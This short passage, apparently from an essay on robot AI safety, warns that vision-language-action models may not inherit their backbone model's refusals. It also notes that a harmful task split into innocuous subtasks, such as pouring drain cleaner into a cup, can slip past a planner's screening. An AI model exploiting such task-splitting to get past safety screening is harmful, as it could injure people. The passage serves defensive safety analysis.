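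Until such tests show otherwise, developers shouldn't assume that a VLA inherits its backbone's refusals. The planner can screen requests before passing anything to the VLA, but it has to judge the whole task. The subtask "pour the bottle into the cup" is harmless if the bottle contains juice but dangerous if it contains drain cleaner, even though the movement is the same.
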